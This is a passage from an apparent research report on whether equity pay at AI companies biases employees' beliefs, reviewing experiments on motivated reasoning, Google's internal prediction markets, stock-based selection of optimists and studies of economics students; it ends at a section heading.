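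A test of whether pay changes beliefs must vary the number of shares people own, not just follow the share price. A rising price makes a stake more valuable, but it is also good news about the company, which could make even an unbiased employee more optimistic.

Pay should affect beliefs most where the evidence is ambiguous. Kunda cites research by Dunning and colleagues in which people were more likely to call themselves above average on vague traits than on clear ones, and less likely to do so when they had to use a specific definition of the trait. Owning stock should therefore have little effect on an employee's view of what AI can do today, and more effect on their view of whether society will cope with what AI can do in ten years.

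Rewarding accuracy should reduce the bias, but the timing may matter. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who learned that they would have to justify their conclusions judged more carefully, and did so only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. An AI company that wants careful forecasts from its staff might therefore need to ask for them before the staff look at the evidence.

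Theories of wishful thinking differ on whether rewarding accuracy makes people more realistic. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people become more realistic when mistakes would do them more harm. In Mayraz's model, beliefs depend directly on what people stand to gain, so even someone with a strong reason to be accurate may remain biased. If a bonus for accuracy failed to make employees more realistic, that would count against Brunnermeier and Parker's explanation, but pay could still be influencing their beliefs.

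## What happens to beliefs when the stake is assigned by chance?

People who are assigned a side or a stake by chance tend to adopt beliefs that suit it. The effect is most reliable when they also have to argue for their side and the evidence is ambiguous. Experiments in which people had money at stake but no side to argue have produced conflicting results.

Researchers assign stakes by chance because people normally choose their own. Practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases tend to favour their clients, but Spamann (2024), citing Eigen and Listokin, points out that those lawyers chose which side to work for. A lawyer who represents injured workers may have sympathised with them since before law school.

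Assigning stakes at random avoids this problem, as in the earlier example of a company that paid half its new engineers in cash. Any later gap between the groups is due to the stake or to luck, and luck matters less as the groups grow. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 13 points, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is 2.6 points with 50 people in each group and 0.8 points with 500.

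Many of these experiments give two groups opposite stakes, so the gap between their beliefs is the sum of two shifts. If one group moves up by 3 points and the other down by 3, the gap is 6 points, twice the effect of either stake.

### Reading a case from one side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each knew that the other had the same testimony, and that a judge had read it and decided on an award.

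*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Each participant guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Each plaintiff and defendant then had half an hour to agree on a payment, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, so the plaintiff stood to gain a little from a high award and the defendant from a low one.

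Some pairs learned their roles before reading the papers. The others learned their roles just before the bargaining, after they had read the papers and made their guesses. Their guesses therefore show what people believed before they had a side to favour.

By the time they bargained, everyone had a role and the same money at stake. Yet talks failed in 28% of the pairs that had known their roles while reading the evidence, compared with 6% of the pairs that learned them afterwards. If a stake could bias beliefs equally well at any time, the second group should have become just as biased once they learned their roles. The bias therefore seems to enter mainly while people are taking in the evidence. Autor suggests that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. But the second group had also just written down an unbiased guess, and they may have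 wanted to stand by it. The design cannot separate this effect from the effect of reading without a role.

Other work on the same case supports the first explanation. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Loewenstein and others in which each side remembered more arguments in its own favour and expected a judge to find those arguments better. Kunda's theory predicts this selective memory.

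The result has been replicated, though the size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely similar results. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculated that knowing one's role first widened the gap in guesses about the award by 0.93 standard deviations in the original and 0.39 in the replication.

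Bargaining over wages produces a similar bias. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate as a union or as management, with a strike that cost both sides money if they failed to agree. Each side's idea of a fair wage favoured itself, and the pairs with the largest biases had longer strikes.

### Advisers on commission

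Commissions are closer to pay than courtroom roles are. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client and offered them a commission on one of the two. Some advisers learned about the commission before they judged the investments, and others only afterwards. As in the accident case, those who knew about the incentive first were more biased by it. They were more inclined to believe that the client would prefer the investment that paid them.

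Schwardmann and colleagues put this effect at 1.5 standard deviations in a sample of 900 online workers. This is the largest effect in their list of laboratory studies. However, the advisers were not paid for stating their beliefs accurately, so some may have reported a belief that excused their advice.

An experiment by Chen and Gesche, also on that list, is harder to dismiss. People who had earned a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves than people who had not. They were now risking their own money, which suggests they had come to believe their own advice. But the experiment had only 99 participants, so the estimate is imprecise.

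Money can also change what people believe about themselves. The blog post *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which people took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. This raised their confidence in their own results by 6 percentage points in a sample of 688, even when they were betting on those results. A similar experiment with written persuasion, by Solda and others, found a much smaller effect, about two thirds of one correct answer on a scale up to 31. A founder who has to persuade investors is in much the same position as these participants, but has far more to gain and years to practise.

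### Debaters who don't choose their side

Schwardmann and colleagues wanted to know whether people with experience and strong motives would persuade themselves as readily as students in a laboratory. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021, two in person and two online. In each round, debaters are assigned a motion and a side, prepare for 15 minutes, and debate for about an hour. One of the 19 motions was to regret freedom of movement in the European Union.

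The researchers asked debaters three kinds of question just before and just after each debate. Debaters judged how likely certain factual statements were to be true, each of which would help one side if true. They estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win in the other rooms, where other people were arguing it, so that confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Debaters earned more for accurate answers to the first two kinds of question.

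The two groups had the same factual beliefs at the start of the competition, before anyone was assigned a side, but their beliefs differed after 15 minutes of preparation.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that helpful facts are true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability of winning in other rooms (online only) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
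| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The gap in donations before the debate could easily be due to chance, but the other gaps are much too large for that. Being assigned to a side shifted factual beliefs more than sharing that side's politics did (7.2 points versus 4.6), although most of the debaters were fairly liberal, which would have made political differences look small.

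After an hour of hearing the other side, the two groups were still about as far apart. The debaters did listen, since online the average number of arguments they could give for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But the gap in factual beliefs shrank only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the gap in confidence grew slightly. When the researchers repeated the factual questions at the end of the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% as large as straight after the debates, even though the debaters had argued about at least one other subject in between. Nobody followed them for longer than that, so the effect could have faded within a week.

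More experienced debaters were less biased about facts. The gap was about 4 points among those with more than the median years of debating, compared with 10 points among the rest. Experience made no difference to their confidence that their side would win elsewhere. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side also received higher scores, so a competitor has little reason to get rid of the bias.

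The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in the laboratory studies the researchers used for comparison. The researchers suggest that journals may favour striking results, and that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which opinions move easily. The topic did matter in this study. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the study's average.

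None of this is strictly a pay effect, because the debaters earned nothing if the convenient facts turned out to be true, and may not even have wanted them to be true. Someone who spends 15 minutes thinking of arguments for one side ends up with more arguments for that side, and will be biased if she forgets why she has more. The researchers found some evidence that this happened. An AI company's spokesperson or recruiter could become more hopeful in the same way, even on a fixed salary.

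### Money with nothing to argue

To isolate the effect of money on beliefs, an experiment has to give people a financial stake in an outcome but no one to persuade. Mayraz ran such an experiment for *Wishful Thinking* (2011). Participants looked at charts of an asset's past prices and predicted a later price, with a bonus for accuracy. Some would also earn more if the later price was high, and others if it was low.

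Participants who gained from high prices predicted higher prices. A purely calculating participant in their position might have predicted low prices as insurance, to earn something either way. The bias was smaller when the chart left less uncertainty about the price. For this report's question, the experiment is the most direct evidence that a financial stake alone can change a forecast.

Other experiments have not found a similar effect. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, gave people information about their own abilities, about events that would earn them money, and about events that made no difference to them. Compared with how they treated neutral news, people did not respond more strongly to good financial news than to bad, as they should have if money caused wishful thinking. Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, tested a purely financial setting and also found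 no sign that people gave more weight to good news. On average, they revised their beliefs much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

These results count against the simple theory that any financial stake distorts any belief. But the participants received signals whose reliability they knew, so they had nothing to search for, remember or interpret. They therefore had much less opportunity to reason selectively than someone reading 27 pages of conflicting testimony.

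*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people that tested when wishful thinking appears. Participants identified visual patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They were worse at recognising those patterns, and this bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. The bias disappeared when the patterns signalled a gain instead.

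Ambiguity explains much of the disagreement between these studies, but not all of it. Mayraz found bias in participants who were hoping for gains, whereas Engelmann found that gains did not bias participants even when the patterns were ambiguous. Predicting a price from a chart may leave more room for interpretation than identifying a pattern, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

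If fear is the stronger cause, the prospect of getting rich might distort an AI employee's beliefs less than the prospect of a disaster, or of losing stock the employee has begun to count on. A stock option that starts as a possible gain could feel like a possible loss three years later, once its owner has chosen a house expecting the option to be valuable.

### Can people correct the bias?

Of the two theories in the previous section, the debating study seems to favour the one in which rewarding accuracy does not make people more realistic. Online, the researchers randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not change the bias in factual beliefs. It appeared to reduce the bias in confidence from 9 points to 5, but the difference could have been due to chance.

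However, the larger prize was a weaker incentive than it looks. The debaters' chance of winning it was

1 − (stated probability − truth)²

where the truth is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that a debater's unbiased estimate would have been correct on average, and that having a side moves it by *d*. The expected chance of winning then falls by *d*². Half of the 7-point gap is 3.5 points, and 0.035² is about 0.0012, so the bias costs about 6 cents when the prize is €50 and less than 1 cent when it is €5. Few people would change how they think for 6 cents.

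Schwardmann and colleagues estimate a higher cost, €2 with the larger prize, by comparing debaters with the competition's judges, who answered the same questions but had no side. This estimate assumes that the judges did better only because they weren't deceiving themselves, but they may have known more. Even €2 is not much to someone who has travelled to a tournament to win.

In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), students acted as prosecutors or defence lawyers in a simulated criminal case and predicted the verdict. Stark and Milyavsky report that even an offer of €100 for accurate predictions did not reduce the bias. Mayraz also found that his participants' bias did not depend on how much they earned for accuracy.

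Engelmann and colleagues found that higher rewards for accuracy helped in some of their experiments, but only where extra effort could make the evidence clearer. This fits the other results fairly well. Rereading an ambiguous case doesn't make it less ambiguous, so a student who puts in more effort may only produce more arguments. In AI, a bonus for accuracy might improve estimates of how often a current model makes a certain error, because an engineer can check them by running more tests. It would probably help less with estimates of how society will be coping in 2040.

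Warning people does not seem to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) recall in *Creating Convergence* that bargainers they had told about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. The debating community is also aware of the bias. The competitions' judges predicted that having a side would move factual beliefs by 10.5 points, compared with a true figure of 7.8 online, and their prediction of the effect on confidence was nearly exact.

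Making people look at the evidence they had neglected did help. Babcock and colleagues gave the accident case to 98 business students. After the students read the case materials in their assigned roles, the students in half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case.

| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
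| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

Without the list, the gap between the two sides' guesses was more than two thirds of the actual award. The list apparently removed most of this gap, which suggests that the students could see the weaknesses but had not been looking for them. Only 23 pairs had the list, so the estimate is imprecise, and their remaining gap could plausibly have been as large as $16,000. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher. Some students may have adjusted their guesses because of this hint.

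Stark and Milyavsky tried the same exercise with 468 students at twelve American law schools, randomly assigned to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. Students who disliked ambiguity were more biased to begin with. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in students' predictions of what a court would do, but not in their views of what was fair. The exercise did not work when other researchers tried it with practising lawyers on their real cases. Those researchers suspected that people who care more about the outcome are harder to correct. If so, the exercise might also fail with employees who have years of work and much of their wealth invested in a company.

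### Stakes that last for months or years

A few studies have followed people whose stakes were much larger or lasted much longer. *The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007) studied families who had occupied land on the edge of Buenos Aires. The government decided to buy the land from its legal owners and give it to the families. Some owners accepted the compensation, while others went to court, which delayed the transfer. So whether a family received legal title depended on who happened to own its plot, not on what the family believed.

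The families with titles came to hold beliefs more favourable to free markets. For instance, they were more likely to think that a person can succeed without the support of a large group. They scored 20% higher on an index of such beliefs than neighbours who lived similar lives without titles. Schwardmann and colleagues think this suggests motivated reasoning, since owners may like to believe that people deserve what they have.

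But owning a home also changes what people experience. A family that no longer fears eviction may find that its own efforts bring better results than before. The families did not choose who got a title, so sorting cannot explain the change in their beliefs. However, the natural experiment does not show whether they changed their minds because of what they wanted to believe or what they learned.

Before the 2015 Israeli election, Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. *Valuing Peace* (2019) reports that this shifted votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process. For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo gave people in England money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on questions such as personal responsibility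 and equality.

Owning assets for a few weeks was therefore enough to affect people's political opinions, which are usually hard to change. But neither pair of researchers thinks that people mainly adopted the opinions that would make them richer, since one person's vote could hardly affect the value of their assets. Jha and Shayo found that their investors had become more aware of the economic risks of conflict, and Margalit and Shayo's investors seem to have become more familiar with markets and less distrustful of them.

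Owning stock could affect AI employees in the same way. Karim may start to follow his company's sales because he owns part of it, and become more optimistic because the sales are good. His stock would have caused this change by leading him to learn something true. But his view would still be one-sided if he never became as curious about the company's accidents as about its sales.

### What carries over to AI staff

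These experiments make it likely that a stake in an AI company pushes employees' beliefs in the direction that suits them. AI staff also face most of the conditions under which the bias has appeared. The evidence about AI's long-term effects is highly ambiguous, and many employees have to defend their company to recruits, customers or friends. A disaster would also be frightening, and according to Engelmann and colleagues, people are most prone to wishful thinking when an outcome is frightening.

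We can't infer from these experiments how many points a stock grant adds to someone's estimate that AI will turn out well. Participants in the motorcycle accident experiment had a few dollars at stake for less than an afternoon, while an engineer's stock may be worth more than a house and take years to vest. No experiment has varied stakes over a range that wide. Even with the same debaters and the same rules, the effect varied threefold or more between debating motions.

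Arguing for the same side every day for years could make employees' bias worse. Debaters may have to defend free movement in the morning and attack something they like in the afternoon, and switching sides may be part of why veteran debaters are less biased about facts. But employees, unlike the debaters, see how their earlier predictions turned out.

The people in a random experiment also differ from an AI company's staff. The experiment measures how a stake affects its participants, most of whom would never apply to such a company. Ruth's estimate was already 80% when she arrived, so stock has less room to raise it than to raise Karim's. Some people may also have turned down the job because they knew the money would affect their judgement, which would leave the company with staff who had not worried about it.

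Bargainers and advisers were less biased when they judged the evidence before they knew what they stood to gain. So an engineer who studied the risks of AI carefully before applying to an AI company may keep much of that judgement after receiving stock. The stock is most likely to bias how the engineer judges evidence that arrives later, such as the results of a safety test on a model that the company is about to release.

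## Does company stock attract optimists or create them?

Company stock seems to attract optimists, especially if employees have to give up salary to get it. There is much less evidence that owning it makes people more optimistic. The best records of what employees expected come from betting markets that Google ran for its staff. The bets were too optimistic on average, but inexperience and passing moods explain this better than stock ownership does.

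### Why optimists accept stock

Stock, unlike cash, is worth more to an employee who expects the company to do well. Suppose an engineer can have either $200,000 in cash or $100,000 in cash plus stock with a market price of $80,000. If she thinks the market price is right, the second offer is worth $180,000 to her and she turns it down. Leaving risk aside, she will take it only if she thinks the stock is worth at least $100,000, which is 25% above its market price. The company can therefore recruit optimists by offering stock, without asking candidates what they believe.

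Suppose engineers value the stock at its market price on average, with a standard deviation of 25%. Under the threshold model, 16% of them will take the second offer, and those who do will value the stock at 38% above the market price on average. Each will also cost the company $20,000 less than an engineer paid in cash.

Stock sorts people less strongly when it comes on top of a good salary. If the stock in the second offer had a market price of $120,000, even someone who valued it at 17% below that price would accept. About three quarters of the engineers would take the offer, and on average they would value the stock at only 11% above its market price.

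The second offer also appeals to people who like risk. An engineer who would accept a certain $80 in place of a gamble worth $100 on average would take the offer only if she thought the stock was worth at least 56% more than its market price. *Selection Benefits of Stock-Based Compensation for the Rank-and-File* (Hales, Wang and Williamson, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which people with a more optimistic disposition more often chose pay that depended on a company's future stock price over a fixed salary, even after the researchers adjusted for risk tolerance. A disposition is a lasting trait, so the stock probably did not create it. But general optimism is different from optimism about one company, and choosing a pay scheme in a laboratory matters less than choosing a job.

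The people who chose stock also did better on a hard problem-solving task, although they could not affect the stock price. An employer might therefore want optimists for the quality of their work as well as their lower cost.

Google made offers much like the one in the example. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention* that Laszlo Bock, Google's head of human resources, wrote that the company used the trade of salary for stock as a "recruiting screen". The company reasoned that only risk-seeking, entrepreneurial people would take a pay cut of as much as $100,000. Google was looking for people with an appetite for risk, but it probably hired optimists too.

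### What employers gain

Stock gives most employees only a tiny incentive to work harder, even though that is the obvious reason to give it to them. Someone who owns a hundred-thousandth of a company and adds $100,000 to its value gains $1.

In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) tested three possible reasons for granting options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Options might motivate employees to work harder (incentives), attract the employees who value them most (sorting), or discourage employees from leaving (retention). Using data from three sources on options granted to middle managers, they examined whether the grants were about the right size for each purpose and which kinds of company made them. The results ruled out incentives as the explanation but were consistent with both sorting and retention.

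Another possible reason was that accounting rules treated options more favourably than cash. *Compensating Employees Below the Executive Ranks*, a companion study, estimated that if this were the only reason, the median company would have been paying a high price for better-looking accounts, at 64 cents in real costs for each extra $1 of reported pre-tax income.

Unvested stock can sort employees by optimism through retention, even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose two employees would each forfeit stock with a market price of $300,000 if they resigned. One values it at 25% above the market price and the other at 40% below. The first would feel she was giving up $375,000 and the second only $180,000, so a rival could hire the second for less. The employees who stayed would therefore tend to be the more optimistic ones.

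This argument faces a good objection when a company's shares trade publicly. An optimistic engineer could take the $200,000 in cash and spend half of it on shares. She would have the same $100,000 in cash as under the second offer, but $100,000 of stock at market prices instead of $80,000. Her optimism therefore gives her no reason to accept the second offer.

Bergman and Jenter (2005), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, identified two situations in which a company can still profit from its employees' optimism. The employees may prefer the company's options to the shares they could buy on the market, or the shares may be overpriced, so that the company pays with something worth less than it appears. They also found that companies give options widely when employees are likely to be too optimistic about the stock. If a survey finds more optimism among employees with more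 stock, the stock may therefore not be the cause, because employers may have given it to people who were already optimistic.

The objection is weaker for a company whose shares do not trade publicly, since most people cannot buy them without taking a job there.

None of these pay studies tracked employees' beliefs before and after they received stock. They explain why stock and optimism should go together, but they cannot rule out that stock makes the optimists it attracts even more optimistic.

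### Bets on Google's goals

Between April 2005 and September 2007, Google let employees bet on questions such as whether a project would meet its deadline or how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed 70,706 trades by 1,463 employees. Traders bought and sold securities that paid one unit of play money if a given outcome happened and nothing if it did not. A price of 0.46 therefore implied about a 46% chance of that outcome. At the end of each quarter, traders exchanged their play money for raffle tickets, with prizes totalling $10,000, or $25 to $100 per active trader.

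The traders were more likely than the typical employee to be programmers, and 12% of them subscribed to the company's poker mailing list, compared with 3% of all staff.

In questions with two possible answers, the better outcome for Google traded at an average price of 46% but happened only 20% of the time. These figures count each trade once, so the busiest markets have the most influence. There was little optimism in questions with five possible answers, where the best outcome traded at 24% and happened 27% of the time.

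Across all questions with a clear good and bad answer, traders overpriced the best outcome by about 10 points compared with a neutral one. The bias varied by subject and year.

| Questions | Overpricing of the best outcome |
|---|---|
| Schedules and product quality | 21 points |
| Company news, such as office openings | 18 points |
| Demand for Google's products | 4 points (could be chance) |
| News from outside Google | −10 points |
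| All subjects, 2005 | 21 points |
| All subjects, 2006 | 3 points (could be chance) |
| All subjects, 2007 | 9 points (could be chance) |

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the bias, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of that rise came in 2005, when the bias was largest.

Employees were too optimistic about outcomes they controlled, but slightly too pessimistic about outside events. If owning stock had made them optimistic about anything that would help Google, they should have been too optimistic about outside events as well. They may have overrated their colleagues' ability to get things done, or they may have placed bets to impress their managers. Because the prizes were so small, an employee gave up little by losing some play money to make a project look healthy.

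For six quarters, Google failed to hire a senior executive to lead an important new project, and employees' bets on the hire were pessimistic each time. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) reports that an executive joked at a company meeting about being shocked by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans and made the hire the next quarter.

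The same study found that friends of people working on a project made more optimistic bets about it than other traders did. The project's own staff also seemed to bet more optimistically, although that estimate could be due to chance. Nearly all Google employees received stock, so these traders differed from the others in how close they were to the project.

Google also ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because the results could have counted as inside information. The bets are therefore weak evidence of what employees expected from the stock itself, where a pay effect should be strongest.

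Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared Google with two other companies. At Ford, employees bet on whether focus groups would like new car features, and prices were about 11 points too high. Optimistic bets at Ford always meant buying, so the high prices could have reflected either optimism or a preference for buying over selling. At Koch Industries, a privately owned company that makes basic materials, the markets showed no overall optimism. But Koch's employees were betting on outside events such as commodity prices and elections, and Google's staff were not too optimistic about outside events either, so the result doesn't show that the lack of publicly traded stock made the difference.

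### New employees were the most hopeful

Cowgill and colleagues found that recently hired Google employees made more optimistic bets than those who had been there longer. Sorting would produce this pattern if optimists joined the company and then became less optimistic with experience.

Inexperience could also explain the new employees' optimism. Most came straight from university, and they were most optimistic about deadlines and demand for products. Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, so deadlines were not meant as forecasts. New graduates might not have realised this until they had seen a few deadlines pass. To show that Google attracted optimists, researchers would have to compare its recruits with graduates who took jobs elsewhere.

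The result counts somewhat against a strong pay effect. Google gave smaller grants as it grew, so long-serving employees tended to have received more shares than new ones, yet they made less optimistic bets. But they also had more experience, which could have hidden any optimism that came from their stock.

The bets became more realistic between 2005 and 2007, even though employees' shares became far more valuable. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a larger stake makes people more optimistic, but attrition among traders could explain it even if the average employee was as hopeful as ever. Only about a third of the people who traded in one quarter traded again in the next. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders who did badly were more likely to stop, and that successful traders tended to bet against the optimists.

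Some employers may not want their staff to become more realistic. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four cases at different companies in which senior managers had a prediction market closed or limited after it forecast problems with a project. They suggest several possible motives, including that optimistic employees are useful. They cite a study by Larkin and Leider in which overconfident employees chose pay contracts that rewarded success more steeply, which saved their employers money.

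### Optimism that lasts a day

Google's share price quickly affected the bets. Cowgill and colleagues reported that after the price rose 2% in a day, a fairly ordinary movement, traders overpriced good outcomes by a further 4.4 points. Cowgill and Zitzewitz later put the effect at 3 to 4 points. It disappeared within another day.

Employees became more hopeful about Google when their stock gained value, and the researchers concluded that the cause was mood. An employee whose shares rise on Monday is still richer on Wednesday unless the price has fallen back. If the employees' optimism had come from the size of their stake or from real news about the company, it should have lasted as long as the gain did, but it faded sooner.

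Passing moods cannot explain much lasting optimism. A share price that triples in two and a half years rises by less than 0.2% on an average trading day. At the rate Cowgill and colleagues measured, a daily rise of that size would add less than half a point to the price of a good outcome.

Stock may still make people's moods depend more on how their employer is doing. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied stock compensation using a 98-question job satisfaction survey that Google sent out in daily waves over three weeks in September 2006. Employees with larger grants of stock and options were noticeably more satisfied when the share price had just risen, while those with the smallest grants were slightly less satisfied.

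Google did not assign these grants at random, so it might have given more stock to people whose moods already changed easily. But employees with large grants reacted more strongly than others only to Google's own share price, not to the stock market as a whole. On a personality test, they were, if anything, slightly more emotionally stable than their colleagues. The stock itself therefore probably made them more sensitive to the share price.

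This is the closest these studies come to finding an effect of pay, but it concerns satisfaction, and the researchers did not test whether employees with more stock also made more optimistic bets. The effect was also small. A typical rise in the share price increased the satisfaction of an employee with an average grant by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

On days when the share price rose, employees gave lower scores to job applicants and to colleagues' ideas. An engineering candidate interviewed on such a day was about 0.8 percentage points less likely to pass the round. If good moods simply made people positive about everything, those scores should have gone up.

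### Expecting the stock to rise while the world suffers

All these studies concern optimism about a company or its projects, but a person can value an AI company's stock highly without being optimistic about the outcomes of AI.

Suppose one engineer sees a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would make the stock worthless and an 80% chance that its price will triple. She values it at 2.4 times its current price, so she takes stock instead of cash. Another engineer is certain that AI will turn out well but expects competition to keep the company's profits low. He thinks the current price is about right, so he takes the cash. The offer of stock has attracted the engineer who is more worried about AI.

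The overall effect on a company's staff depends on the correlation between how highly people value the company and how optimistic they are about outcomes. In the earlier example, the 16% of engineers who took the stock valued the company, on average, 1.53 standard deviations above the mean of the whole pool. If the correlation were 0.3, their average optimism about outcomes would be 0.46 standard deviations above the pool's mean, or about 6 points if estimates of a good outcome have a standard deviation of 13 points. If the correlation were −0.3, because people who expect AI companies to become very powerful also find this frightening, the engineers who took the stock would be about 6 points more pessimistic than the pool.

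Pay could influence some beliefs about safety more directly than others. If fixing a flaw in a new model would delay its release and lower the company's value, employees with stock have a financial reason to believe the flaw is minor. They have no such reason to be hopeful about how society will cope with AI in general, unless their hopes for the company depend on society coping well.

Google's markets did not cover safety, but the bets on deadlines suggest that employees at an AI company may well be too hopeful about safeguards they are building themselves, such as a monitoring system that has to be ready by launch day. If they resemble Google's staff, they would be too hopeful because they overrate their own team or are new to the work, and this could happen even on a fixed salary.

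## What have studies of students, officials and bankers found?

Nobody asked Google's employees what they expected of the company before they joined, so their bets could not show where their optimism came from. Researchers have sometimes measured people in other fields before they started. Economics students seem to differ from other students mainly because of who chooses the subject. Government jobs appeal to dishonest students in India but to honest ones in Denmark. The evidence on bankers is harder to interpret because the people studied were already bankers.

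### Does economics make students selfish?

Economics courses usually assume that people pursue their own interests, and economists have long argued about whether learning this makes students behave that way. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned $2, and if both defected, each earned $1. If only one defected, that player earned $3 and the other got nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

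Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Economics students are more likely to be men, and men defected more often than women, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, year of study and the rules of the game. The gap almost disappeared when players could promise to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promises.

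To find out whether training was responsible, Frank and colleagues compared younger and older students who had played without promises.

| Share of choices to defect | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 29.8 points |

In general, older students were more cooperative than younger ones, but among economics majors there was little difference. The researchers took this as a sign that economics training holds students back from becoming more cooperative. However, about two thirds of the later gap between economics majors and other students was already there in the first two years. The younger and older students were also different people, so if the most cooperative economics majors switched to other subjects after a year or two, the gap would widen even if no one became more or less cooperative.

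Frank and colleagues also questioned the same students at the beginning and end of a semester. Students in two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class said how likely they were to return a lost envelope containing $100, or to tell a supplier about a billing error in their favour. Economics students were more likely than astronomy students to report less honest intentions the second time, especially in the class whose lecturer emphasised game theory. This was a better design, but it recorded only what students said they would do. After a semester of hearing about self-interest, they may just have become franker about their own. The researchers thought their evidence for an effect of training was weaker than their evidence that economists are different.

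Their survey of professors had a similar weakness. In it, 9.3% of economists reported giving nothing to charity, compared with 1.1% to 4.2% of professors in other groups of disciplines. That 9.3% was only seven of 75 economists, and nobody checked what the professors had actually given.

In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) urged readers to watch what economists do instead of what they say or how they play games. The researchers left envelopes containing money in classrooms, and people returned more of them from economics classes than from others. But the researchers could not tell who had picked up an envelope or what that person had been like before studying economics.

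### Donations before the first lecture

The University of Zurich asked all its students every semester whether they wanted to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) examined 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. New students had to decide before attending any lectures, so university teaching could not have influenced their first answer.

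| Share who gave to at least one fund | Economics and business students | Other students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First semester | 68.0% | 72.8% | 5 points |
| First stage (about two years, including the first semester) | 67.2% | 71.1% | 4 points |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% | 14 points |
| Doctoral students | 61.3% | 60.6% | −1 point |

The main-stage figures alone cannot show whether economics teaching caused the 14-point gap, because students have to pass an exam to reach that stage. Many fail, so the rows do not describe the same people. When Frey and Meier followed individual students, they found no clear sign that taking more economics made them less likely to give.

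Students choose between economics and business only after the exam. In the main stage, 66% of economics students gave, compared with 54% of business students. The business courses don't seem to have caused this 12-point gap, because it was just as large in the first stage, before the two groups' courses diverged. At that point, 73% of those who later chose economics gave, compared with 61% of those who later chose business.

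These figures leave some room for an effect of training, since giving fell by about 7 points in both groups in the main stage but by only about 1 point among other students. This comparison is rough because the groups include partly different students at each stage. The analysis of individuals is more reliable, but not very precise. Its best estimate is that each additional semester of economics reduced the odds of giving by about 2%, with a margin of error from an 8% fall to a 4% rise. Over eight semesters, a student who started with a 50% chance of giving could end up with a chance between 34% and 57%. These estimates come from the quarter of students who changed their decision at least once, so the effect on the whole student body would be smaller. Frey and Meier's evidence for sorting is therefore stronger than their evidence against training.

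### The students who did not choose economics

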